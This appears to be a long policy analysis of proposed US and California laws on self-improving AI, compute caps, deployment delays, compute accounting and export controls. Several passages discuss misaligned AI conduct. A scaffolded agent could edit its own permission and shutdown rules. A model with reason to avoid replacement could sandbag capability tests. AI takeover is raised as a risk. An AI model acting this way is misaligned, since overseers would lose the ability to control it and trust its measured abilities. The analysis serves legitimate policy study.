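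A further ban matters more for improvement loops. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company. Because the ban applies to systems, it covers the scaffold around a model as well.

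Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would regulate models. At the end of September, Khanna had not yet introduced the bill and had only given a summary of it to the broadcaster CNBC. According to the description of that summary in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

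The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, monitor self-improving AI, but it would not ban anything. The sponsors' summary, published by Whitesides' office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, lists three tasks for CAISI. It would track how far AI systems develop later models on their own. When it tested a frontier model before release, it would have to measure the model's ability to do AI research without help. It could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

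Cappelletti considers the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### "Easily modified"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 with a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The wording may have changed before they introduced the bill, since Cappelletti's report of September 23 has only "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed".

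Without the phrase, a company could keep a system one small step short of the limit and take that step whenever it liked. The 1994 US ban on large gun magazines used similar language for the same reason, covering any magazine that someone could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds.

A scaffold is one of the easiest modifications anyone can make to a model, so the phrase covers scaffolds without mentioning them. Suppose a model falls short of human ability when it answers questions one at a time, but reaches it with tools, memory and repeated attempts. Under the summary's definition the bare model would already be superintelligence, even if its developer had never built that scaffold. Let $c(m)$ be the cost of a modification $m$ in money, time and skill, $A$ the ability of the modified system, and $H$ the human level. The ban then applies to a system $s$ if

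$$\min_{m:\,A(s+m)\,\ge\,H} c(m) \le E$$

where $E$ is the most that a modification can cost and still count as easy. The summary gives no value for $E$. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's may not be easy, but anyone who downloads a finished scaffold can use it within minutes. Each newly published scaffold can lower the minimum cost and none can raise it. A model could therefore become illegal after its release because of software that a stranger wrote.

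The requirement of "a broad range" of tasks limits this effect. Many of the largest measured gains from scaffolds came from tuning to one benchmark, and a scaffold that doubles a model's success at fixing software bugs does not improve its performance in law or medicine. General-purpose tools such as web search, long-term memory and a second model that checks the first are more likely to raise performance broadly enough to matter.

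Under this definition, the person at risk is whoever develops or deploys the *unmodified* system. By contrast, an earlier Senate bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would put duties on anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system. It would require federal testing of systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and someone who built a powerful scaffold around such a system could arguably have to take part in the testing programme. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, it also defines artificial superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

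### Four test cases

The three proposals give different results for four ordinary pieces of software. The table assumes that the final texts match the published quotations and summaries.

| Software | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that rewrites its own scaffold, with fixed weights | Probably illegal | Probably legal, unless it changes its own controls | No limits; may affect test results |
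| Hyperparameter search | Probably legal | Legal | No limits; could distort the figures |
| Coding agent that a company's researchers use | Probably illegal | Unclear | No limits; the main thing CAISI would measure |
| Public driver script | Legal by itself | Legal | No effect unless a laboratory uses it |

An agent like the one in *Self-Harness* modifies its own functions, which is one of the traits Roll Call lists. The trait belongs to the system, so the agent has it even though its weights stay the same. The ban would cover a harmless agent that fixes calendar programs as well as a dangerous one, unless the full text limits which modifications count.

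The first half of the ban in Khanna's bill would probably not cover the same agent, since the model inside it never improves, but the second half could. An agent that is free to edit its whole scaffold can edit its permission and stopping rules, and so its own containment. An edit that let it run commands without asking would look very much like a change to its controls. Banning such edits is sensible because a developer can comply by preventing the agent from editing the files that contain those rules, while leaving the rest of the scaffold editable.

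A hyperparameter is a setting that people fix before training, such as the step size $\eta$ in the rule that adjusts a model's weights. A search program trains the model with many settings and keeps the ones that work best. Engineers did this long before chatbots, often with a few lines of code and no AI. The program automates a piece of AI research, but the Sanders-Casar text refers to the process of research as a whole, so a court would probably find that the bill doesn't cover the program.

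The search is a bigger problem for the Monitoring Act because the reported share of automated work depends on what a company counts. A team might design 5 experiments by hand and start one search that runs 500 trials. Counted by experiment, a program ran $500/505$ of them, or 99%, without human review, but if the company counts tasks, as Anthropic did, the search is only one task out of six. A company could honestly report either figure, so CAISI would need to prescribe the method before it could compare companies, though the bill does let it ask for their methodology.

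The researchers' coding agent is the most important case. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model-development work in August, so its ability to automate AI research is hard to deny. Whether Khanna's bill would ban it depends on what "recursively" means. Anthropic reads the term narrowly, as requiring full autonomy, and nothing in use today breaks the rule on that reading. If the term includes loops in which people review the results, the ban would stop much of the research at the leading companies until the agency approved it.

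A driver script such as autoresearch's has no abilities of its own, and none of the three proposals seems to regulate publishing it. But the Sanders-Casar bill might cover running it. Someone who gives the script to a coding agent on a home computer has a system that automates AI research, if only on a tiny model, and the quoted parts of the bill contain no minimum size.

### Would an AI improve itself?

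Khanna's ban on changing core objectives or shutdown controls is written for a model that acts on its own initiative. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that capable AIs would mostly have good reasons not to improve themselves. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system with goals would act.

People have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, because nobody knows how to make its goals match theirs. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and he argues that an AI would face it too if it built a more capable successor. Suppose a system is rewarded in training for making paper clips, which it does by bending metal, and it comes to pursue bending itself. It then trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor learns to cast clips in moulds. The successor makes more paper clips, but judged by the first system's goal, it wastes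 metal that could have been bent. The first system could prevent this only if it could find its own goals among billions of weights and transfer them, which is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment.

The outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib rates three of the six possible orders as highly dangerous. In all three, the AI can align a successor before it recognises any risk, so it never has a reason to pause. He thinks these orders are unlikely because recognising the danger seems easiest and aligning a successor hardest. The first AI able to improve itself would therefore probably hold back. He also argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than humans can. He predicts that progress would stall for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their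 way".

That condition matters because in existing loops a company sets the task and the model does it, regardless of what the model would choose. Salib could answer that today's models don't yet understand the risk, but then his argument can't be relied on for protection now. His argument is also weakest for scaffolds. An agent that rewrites its scaffold keeps the same weights, and presumably most of the same goals, so the result threatens it much less than a retrained successor would.

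If Salib is right about later models, testing becomes harder, because a model with reason to avoid being replaced would also have reason to do badly on a test of its ability to do AI research. CAISI's measurements would then be too low. Salib wants lawmakers to pay more attention to other dangers, such as hacking, deception and deliberate misuse, but he doesn't offer his argument as a case against regulation.

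### Would the ban outlaw today's AI?

Reason argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would make existing AI illegal. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own claim, in a September press release, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are traits listed in the bill. It is debatable whether the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier. The criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. Sanders and Casar's summary puts the maximum at 20 years in prison, with a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares this to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

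Reason is right, judging by the quoted wording. The ban on possession makes the problem worse because it could apply to anyone who has downloaded a capable coding model.

The sponsors would probably accept part of this charge, because they cite what current models can do as a reason for the bill. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. According to their summary, the new department would also supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. That could work for some traits, but removing the ability to do AI research would be very hard, because editing training code takes mostly the same skills as editing any other code.

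Sanders and Casar also point out that the companies have made similar promises themselves. Meta said last year that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a comparable commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. Casar says that leaving each company to act on its own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some of the companies' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These are serious arguments for stopping some development, but they don't address the complaint that the bill's wording covers too much.

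Other critics differ over how much of the plan to keep. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejected it because more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements. According to Casar, some people in the industry objected to a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement exists.

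The Monitoring Act largely avoids the overbreadth problem, because a definition that covers too much would create extra paperwork, not prison sentences. Whitesides argues that Washington is "flying blind" on how quickly companies are handing AI research to machines. His bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. But CAISI could only request the figures, and apparently only from companies that had agreed to testing. A company that wanted to hide a fast improvement loop could decline to sign a testing agreement.

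### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some people who support a ban also worry about its wording. One corporate lawyer with experience at technology companies argues that a definition based on outcomes, such as "AI that could lead to human extinction", will fail. A ban has to work before the harm happens, but nobody can prove in advance that a system would cause extinction, so a developer's lawyers can always argue that their client's system would not. If lawmakers use a compute limit instead, those lawyers will work out how to stay just below it. The corporate lawyer wants bans to name precursor capabilities as precisely as nuclear treaties name the materials needed for a bomb.

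Sanders and Casar's general test, any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, depends on an outcome. Their six listed traits are precursors, but the list gives no quantities. The capacity to automate AI research has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas an inspector can weigh uranium. A bill could apply the ban only to systems that complete a set share of standard research tasks without help. Like any capability test, this one would have to specify a scaffold.

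A precise law can also miss its purpose. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular models and features, some of them mostly cosmetic, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI precursors may also omit the decisive method, since nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence. That is a reason to keep a general clause as well, though perhaps one that lets an agency add traits in advance instead of one that prosecutors apply afterwards.

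Casar now seems interested in something narrower. On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill would consist almost entirely of that definition, which would have to specify whether a new scaffold counts as improvement, whether the AI must be improving itself or may be improving a different model, and how much human review exempts a loop from the ban. California lawmakers now face the same questions. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that on December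 7 a state senator introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

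## California's SB 27 and limits on AI research

A moratorium on self-improving AI needs a definition of self-improvement. Another California bill introduced on the same day, December 7, 2026, avoids much of that problem. State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much computing power the largest companies may use for AI research of any kind. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, as its sponsors. The legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

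### A cap and a delay

SB 27 puts its main limits on "very large frontier developers". Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, explain that the term covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay. Only research on models above that size counts toward the billion, so a company might escape the law by shifting research to smaller ones. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

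From April 1, 2027, these companies could use no more than a set percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The limit would apply even to experiments that people designed and ran without help from AI, so it is broader than the limit on recursive self-improvement that Focal News describes. The regulator therefore wouldn't have to decide how much human involvement exempts a self-improvement loop.

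The bill also delays the use of new models in research. For a fixed period after anyone last changed the weights of a model above $10^{25}$ operations, the company may only train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The company may not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the architecture or training of frontier models. The ban on using output would presumably stop a company from training its next model on text that the new model wrote.

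The delay runs from the last change to a model's weights, so it would never end for a model that a company retrained a little every week. The company would have to freeze a copy for its researchers. But a new scaffold wouldn't restart the delay. Once a model's delay had ended, a company could put it in a scaffold that an automatic search had just produced and set it to work on training code the same day.

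The bill leaves blank both the percentage for the cap and the length of the delay. The April start is ambitious, because a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

### Monthly reports and the emergency office

Each company would have to publish a monthly report on what its models can do and how it divides its computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and customers. The reports would also include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work. People judge this badly, as METR's earlier trial of developers showed, so the computing figures are probably more useful.

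From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, could impose further requirements. Data Governance Signal reports that the office could set its own limits on computing power, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing power for risk mitigation. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance.

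Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. That is much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. The office could also tighten the caps as well as relax them, whereas the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act can only rise. But the office would need staff who understand AI research, and a company could challenge its findings in court each time.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the text also leaves that percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a single violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue might accept to stay ahead.

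### Which hours count?

Suppose a laboratory sells a coding agent and also trains its own models. Its agents spend some of their time tuning the product's scaffold and some improving the training code for the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is a November proposal for how companies should account for their computing power. It counts work as capabilities research if the work has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. The table applies SB 27 and this rule to the laboratory's chip-hours for one month.

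| Use of the chips | Share of hours | Counts under SB 27? | Counts under Dean and Larsen's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 65% | No | Only conversations the company trains on |
| Monitoring for misuse | 7% | No | No |
| Safety research | 11% | Probably not | Only if it also makes models more capable |
| Training the next model | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments designed by staff | 4% | Yes | Yes |
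| Agents improving training code, with their test runs | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Agents tuning the product's scaffold | 3% | Unclear | Probably |

The hours that clearly count under SB 27 come to 14%, or 17% with the scaffold work. If the legislature chose a cap of 15%, the laboratory would comply only if the scaffold work did not count.

The laboratory would argue that tuning a product is not frontier research, and the wording of the delay helps it, since a scaffold is neither an architecture nor a training process. The regulator could answer that the laboratory's own researchers use the same coding agent, so a better scaffold also speeds up work on the next model. One compromise would divide the hours by use. If all customers used the coding agent, the research share of the scaffold work would be

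$$3\% \times \frac{2}{65+2} \approx 0.09\%$$

and the total would stay just above 14%. That seems too low if the new scaffold makes every research agent twice as productive. Dean and Larsen's rule would catch the full 3%, but it would also catch a great deal of product engineering that nobody considers dangerous.

The delay is similarly unclear about scaffolds. If the laboratory finishes a new model on April 10 and the delay is 90 days, the model can't edit training code until July 9. Tuning the product's scaffold is not clearly among the permitted uses or the forbidden ones. Lifland and colleagues also find the delay's definition somewhat vague and think it may have to be more specific before anyone can enforce it.

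Hours are not quite the right unit either, because SB 27 counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. Imagine 100 chip-hours split equally between two types of chip, with 20 hours of research, all on the older type. If the company rates both types equally, research takes 20% of its computing power. If it rates an hour on the older type at half an hour on the newer one, the share is

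$$\frac{20 \times 0.5}{50 \times 0.5 + 50} \approx 13\%$$

and the same work fits under a 15% cap. Such a rating may be perfectly reasonable. The problem is that the company can pick it after seeing the result, and companies with many types of chip have the most room to do so.

### How much each limit would slow research

Dean and Larsen give the example of a cap that makes a company cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, a factor of 3.3. In Cotra's calculation, labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods. If labour stayed the same, the cut would slow that search by a factor of $\sqrt{3.3}$, or about 1.8. But AI agents also need chips, so the more of the labour they do, the closer the slowdown comes to 3.3. The effect also fades as the company gets more chips, because with 3.3 times as many it could do as much research on 20% of its computing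 power as it once did on 66%.

Larsen and Dean posted the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the post, they roughly estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI progress, by a year. They are not very confident in the proposal's details, and they think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

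A delay works differently. If each generation of models takes $T$ months to build and has to wait $L$ months before it can help with the next, progress slows by at most

$$\frac{T+L}{T}$$

A three-month wait would slow progress by up to a factor of 1.5 if each model generation takes six months, and by up to a factor of 4 if automation shortens a generation to one month. The real effect would be smaller because older models would keep working during the wait. A delay therefore has little effect at today's pace and much more once AI does most of the research, when a slowdown would matter most. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but think the best policy would combine caps with a delay, as SB 27 does.

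In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. His wait would start only when a model is much stronger than the last, which spares small updates, while SB 27's starts after any change to the weights. Applying SB 27's wait requires only the date of that change, but applying Amodei's requires measuring how much stronger the model is, and the result may depend on the scaffold.

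Models trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations are exempt from SB 27's delay, which Lifland and colleagues consider one of its two main weaknesses. They think training methods probably improve fast enough for a new model below this threshold to outperform the older, larger models still permitted under a delay of several months. If the best permitted model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the delay were six months, methods would have to become three times as efficient in half a year, or nine times in a year. With a three-month delay, they would have to become 81 times as efficient in a year. A shorter delay is therefore harder to evade in this way, but it also has less effect. Removing the exemption, as they recommend, would allow a longer delay, and the billion-dollar test would still protect small firms.

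### SB 11 and AB 1

According to Mowshowitz, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) is probably referring to this bill when it mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Under SB 27, the laboratory in the example above could keep its agents working on training code if it stayed within the cap and used an older model. Under a moratorium, if the definition of self-improvement covered supervised work, the laboratory might have to stop them, however few hours they used.

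AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53 instead. Mowshowitz explains that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from $10^{26}$ operations to $10^{25}$, add stronger enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would then have to assess how their models might contribute to self-improvement, which SB 53 doesn't specifically require. AB 1 would also place independent evaluators inside the companies. The bill wouldn't itself limit the amount of research, but the evaluators could see how a loop works, including the scaffolds and drivers that a monthly computing total doesn't show.

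Mowshowitz supports both bills but would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried more about officials carrying it out badly. He reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also supports both, while another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about caps on a share of computing power.

### Routine work and self-improvement

A cap counts every hour of research the same, whether an engineer reads every change or a driver accepts whatever improves the score. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A law based on configurations could depend, for example, on whether the agent can edit its own tests, whether a person approves each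 change, and whether the result goes straight into the next model. It could leave most of the laboratory's 2% alone and concentrate on a single driver that trains successors overnight with nobody watching. But to enforce it, inspectors would have to look inside each loop, and a company could change its configuration in minutes.

Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a system proposing, making, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Under their gateway plan, most tuning of the example product's scaffold would probably go ahead as routine work, while edits to the next model's training process would need human approval. One such edit may use only seconds of computing time, too little to show up in a monthly report.

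They tested the plan on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in experiments, and concluded that it would have stopped three before they took effect. This is a thought experiment by the plan's designers, so it's weak evidence that the gateway would work in a real laboratory. They reject a moratorium because it would need a way to verify compliance and the agreement of every leading developer in every major jurisdiction, which is unlikely soon.

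The gateway and the cap address different dangers. A company could get approval for every important change and still move too fast for anyone to understand the results. It could also stay well under a 15% cap while one unreviewed change removes a safeguard from its next model.

### Can anyone check the accounts?

A company close to its cap would have a reason to relabel research as product development or safety work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing with a large effect on capabilities can be classified as something else. Under their proposal, the company would log every job with its owner, code and data, and record which jobs an agent had started. This matters for improvement loops because an agent may use few chips itself while launching experiments that use thousands.

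The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. It would choose these at random, in proportion to the computing power they used. If a share $q$ of that computing power belonged to mislabelled projects, the chance that a sample of 30 included at least one would be

$$1-(1-q)^{30}$$

or about 79% when $q$ is 5%. An auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, which a company would hardly write to give itself away.

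Dean and Larsen think this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. A tight cap therefore needs much more accurate accounts than a loose one.

SB 27 falls short of this for now. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill does not require independent verification of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and gives the regulator no power to audit in the meantime. Whistleblowers and the threat of fines would help, but they are a poor substitute for access to the records. AB 1's evaluators could fill the gap if the legislature passed both bills and gave them the job.

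### Moving the research elsewhere

A laboratory might respond by moving out of California. Many of its chips are probably in other states already, so the law would have to apply to computing power outside California to have much effect. If it did so for any company that does business in the state, moving the head office to Texas wouldn't exempt the laboratory, but the laboratory would surely argue in court that California was regulating the rest of the country.

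Moving the research to another company may be easier. A startup that doesn't meet the billion-dollar test could use a laboratory's newest model for AI research with no delay, and the startup's computing power wouldn't count toward the laboratory's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the laboratory. The legislature could close part of this gap by counting research that a laboratory pays for or later buys, but it would be much harder to stop a laboratory from learning of a method that a startup had published.

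A common objection to any American slowdown is that China would win the race. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a fair point as long as Chinese developers depend on American progress. It wouldn't apply to methods they discovered themselves, and a long slowdown would give them time to catch up.

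Congress may settle the matter first by overriding state law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically about AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced the bill. SB 27 would be an obvious candidate for override, since a limit on AI research is specifically about model development.

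### Safety research under a cap

Limits on AI research could also slow the work that makes AI safer. SB 27 partly avoids this by letting companies run new models for safety and security during the delay, and the monthly reports list risk mitigation separately from other research. The hard cases are projects that do both. A better way to make a model follow instructions might prevent accidents and also make the model a more useful researcher. Dean and Larsen would count that work toward the cap, which prevents companies from relabelling other research as safety work but gives them a reason to drop projects that do both. A looser rule would protect those projects but would be easier to abuse.

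A cap also doesn't determine how a company uses the chips it frees, so the company could use all of them to serve paying customers. The emergency office's power to require a minimum share for risk mitigation may therefore matter more for safety research than the cap does.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports this with an economic model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the baseline assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. Cutting capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability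 arrives, but it also delays better models for customers.

The percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, and nobody has measured that rate. Amodei and Lifland's group both want to use the time gained from a slowdown for safety research, and a minimum share would make that a requirement. If safety research needs more time rather than more chips, the cap and the delay would do more good than they do in Gan's model.

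## Export controls on hacking tools and on model weights

SB 27 would limit how much AI research a company does, but it would not stop the company from selling the scaffolds and drivers it uses. Export controls do restrict who may receive software. In 2013 a group of countries controlled the tools around hacking software but not the hacking software itself. The United States took the opposite approach to AI in 2025, when it controlled the weights of some advanced AI models but not the software around them.

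### The tools around intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member carries it out through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added products for breaking into computers and phones. Their definition of "intrusion software", quoted on the website Just Security, covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions.

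The members then controlled systems and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They also controlled the technology for developing it, which in export law means the know-how.

There are good reasons to control the systems that deliver and manage intrusion software rather than the software itself. The main targets were companies that sell surveillance systems to governments, and their products are mostly equipment for infecting phones and managing the data sent back. Access Now, a digital-rights group, expected such infection systems to count as specially designed for delivering intrusion software. The intrusion software itself ends up on victims' devices, and researchers send each other samples to study. Controlling it could have made an exporter of a victim who carried an infected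 phone across a border.

### Why researchers objected

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office, proposed its version in May 2015 in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a licence to export covered items to every country except Canada. It drew almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sums up the main complaints: the wording covered more than its drafters intended, it put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and the control on know-how could cripple security research.

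A firm hired to test a bank's network needs software that does much of what an intruder's software does, and the definition didn't depend on whether the bank had agreed to the test. "Communicate with" was also very broad, since a laboratory that studies captured malware may need to exchange data with it. The control on know-how was probably worse, because a researcher who found a flaw and explained it to the software's maker abroad might have been exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

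In joint comments, the digital-rights group EFF (2015) and its co-signers asked for broad permission for non-governmental users. They wanted the control on know-how to cover only transfers to governments and transfers for military or police purposes. In effect, they wanted the rule to depend more on the recipient and less on the software.

The US government dropped the draft and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed on three changes. "Command and control" replaced the vaguer words about operating and communicating. The control on know-how no longer applied to reporting a flaw to people who could fix it, or to helping someone respond to an attack. The members also exempted software that only delivers basic updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

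The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect early the next year. It kept the revised list of controlled items but added a licence exception that covers most exports. For a tool on the list, it works roughly like this:

| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Security firm in France | No |
| Government agency in China | Yes |
| Private software company in China | Yes, except to report a flaw or respond to an attack |
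| Bank in China | No |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will use it on systems without the owner's permission | Yes |

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence application. Controls that had alarmed a whole profession would therefore require about one application a week, mostly because of the exceptions. Narrowing them this far took eight years. Even after the 2017 changes, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) found many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

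These controls could already apply to some AI scaffolds. A scaffold built specially to make a model generate or direct intrusion software would probably be on the list, whoever trained the model. A general-purpose coding scaffold would not be, even if a different prompt made it almost as good at the same job.

### "Specially designed"

The difference between those two scaffolds depends on the words "specially designed", which the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't define but American export regulations do. Under the first step of the American test, software counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, or if it is for use with a controlled item. The second step exempts some of that software, such as software developed for general use or for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products. The developer needs documents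 from the time of development to prove that this was the intended use.

A similar control on software specially designed to improve AI models would cover a short driver script that only edits and tests training code, even if a hobbyist wrote it. It probably wouldn't cover AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve also works on mathematics and encryption. Nor would it cover an ordinary coding agent of the kind that Anthropic's researchers use to build new models. The control would therefore miss the software that does the most AI research.

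It would also be easy to game. A company could have its engineers write in the design notes that a new driver is for tuning databases as well as models. That would often be true, since many drivers can do both.

Companies design around numerical limits too. When the United States limited the performance of chips exported to China in 2022, Nvidia made versions just under the limits. Officials could measure those chips and tightened the limits a year later, but they have no comparable way to tighten a test based on purpose.

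A control could instead define the software it covers by what it does. Access Now pointed out that Wassenaar's separate entry for internet surveillance equipment covers only equipment that can map relationships between people from intercepted content, which ordinary equipment for inspecting traffic can't do. A control on drivers might cover those that can start training a successor model without a person's approval. This is a better definition than one based on purpose, but an engineer can add or remove a driver's approval step in a few minutes, whereas a surveillance system takes a specialist company years to build.

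The rule in the last row of the table would be easier to apply to AI, because it depends on what the supplier knows about the customer's plans and hardly at all on how the software works. It would do little about a scaffold posted online for anyone to use, because its author wouldn't know what those users plan to do.

### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that mostly concerned chips but also controlled model weights for the first time. The bureau reasoned that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction.

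Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a new entry on the control list that covered the "parameters" of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, including fine-tuning. The entry defined a parameter as "any value learned during training". Exporters needed a licence to send these parameters to any country, but companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could receive them without one if they stored them securely. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered elsewhere.

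A scaffold, a system prompt and a training script contain no learned values, so the entry didn't cover them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) did require operators of approved data centres to guard "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as the weights. But this was a condition for receiving chips under the programme, and it didn't put the techniques on the control list.

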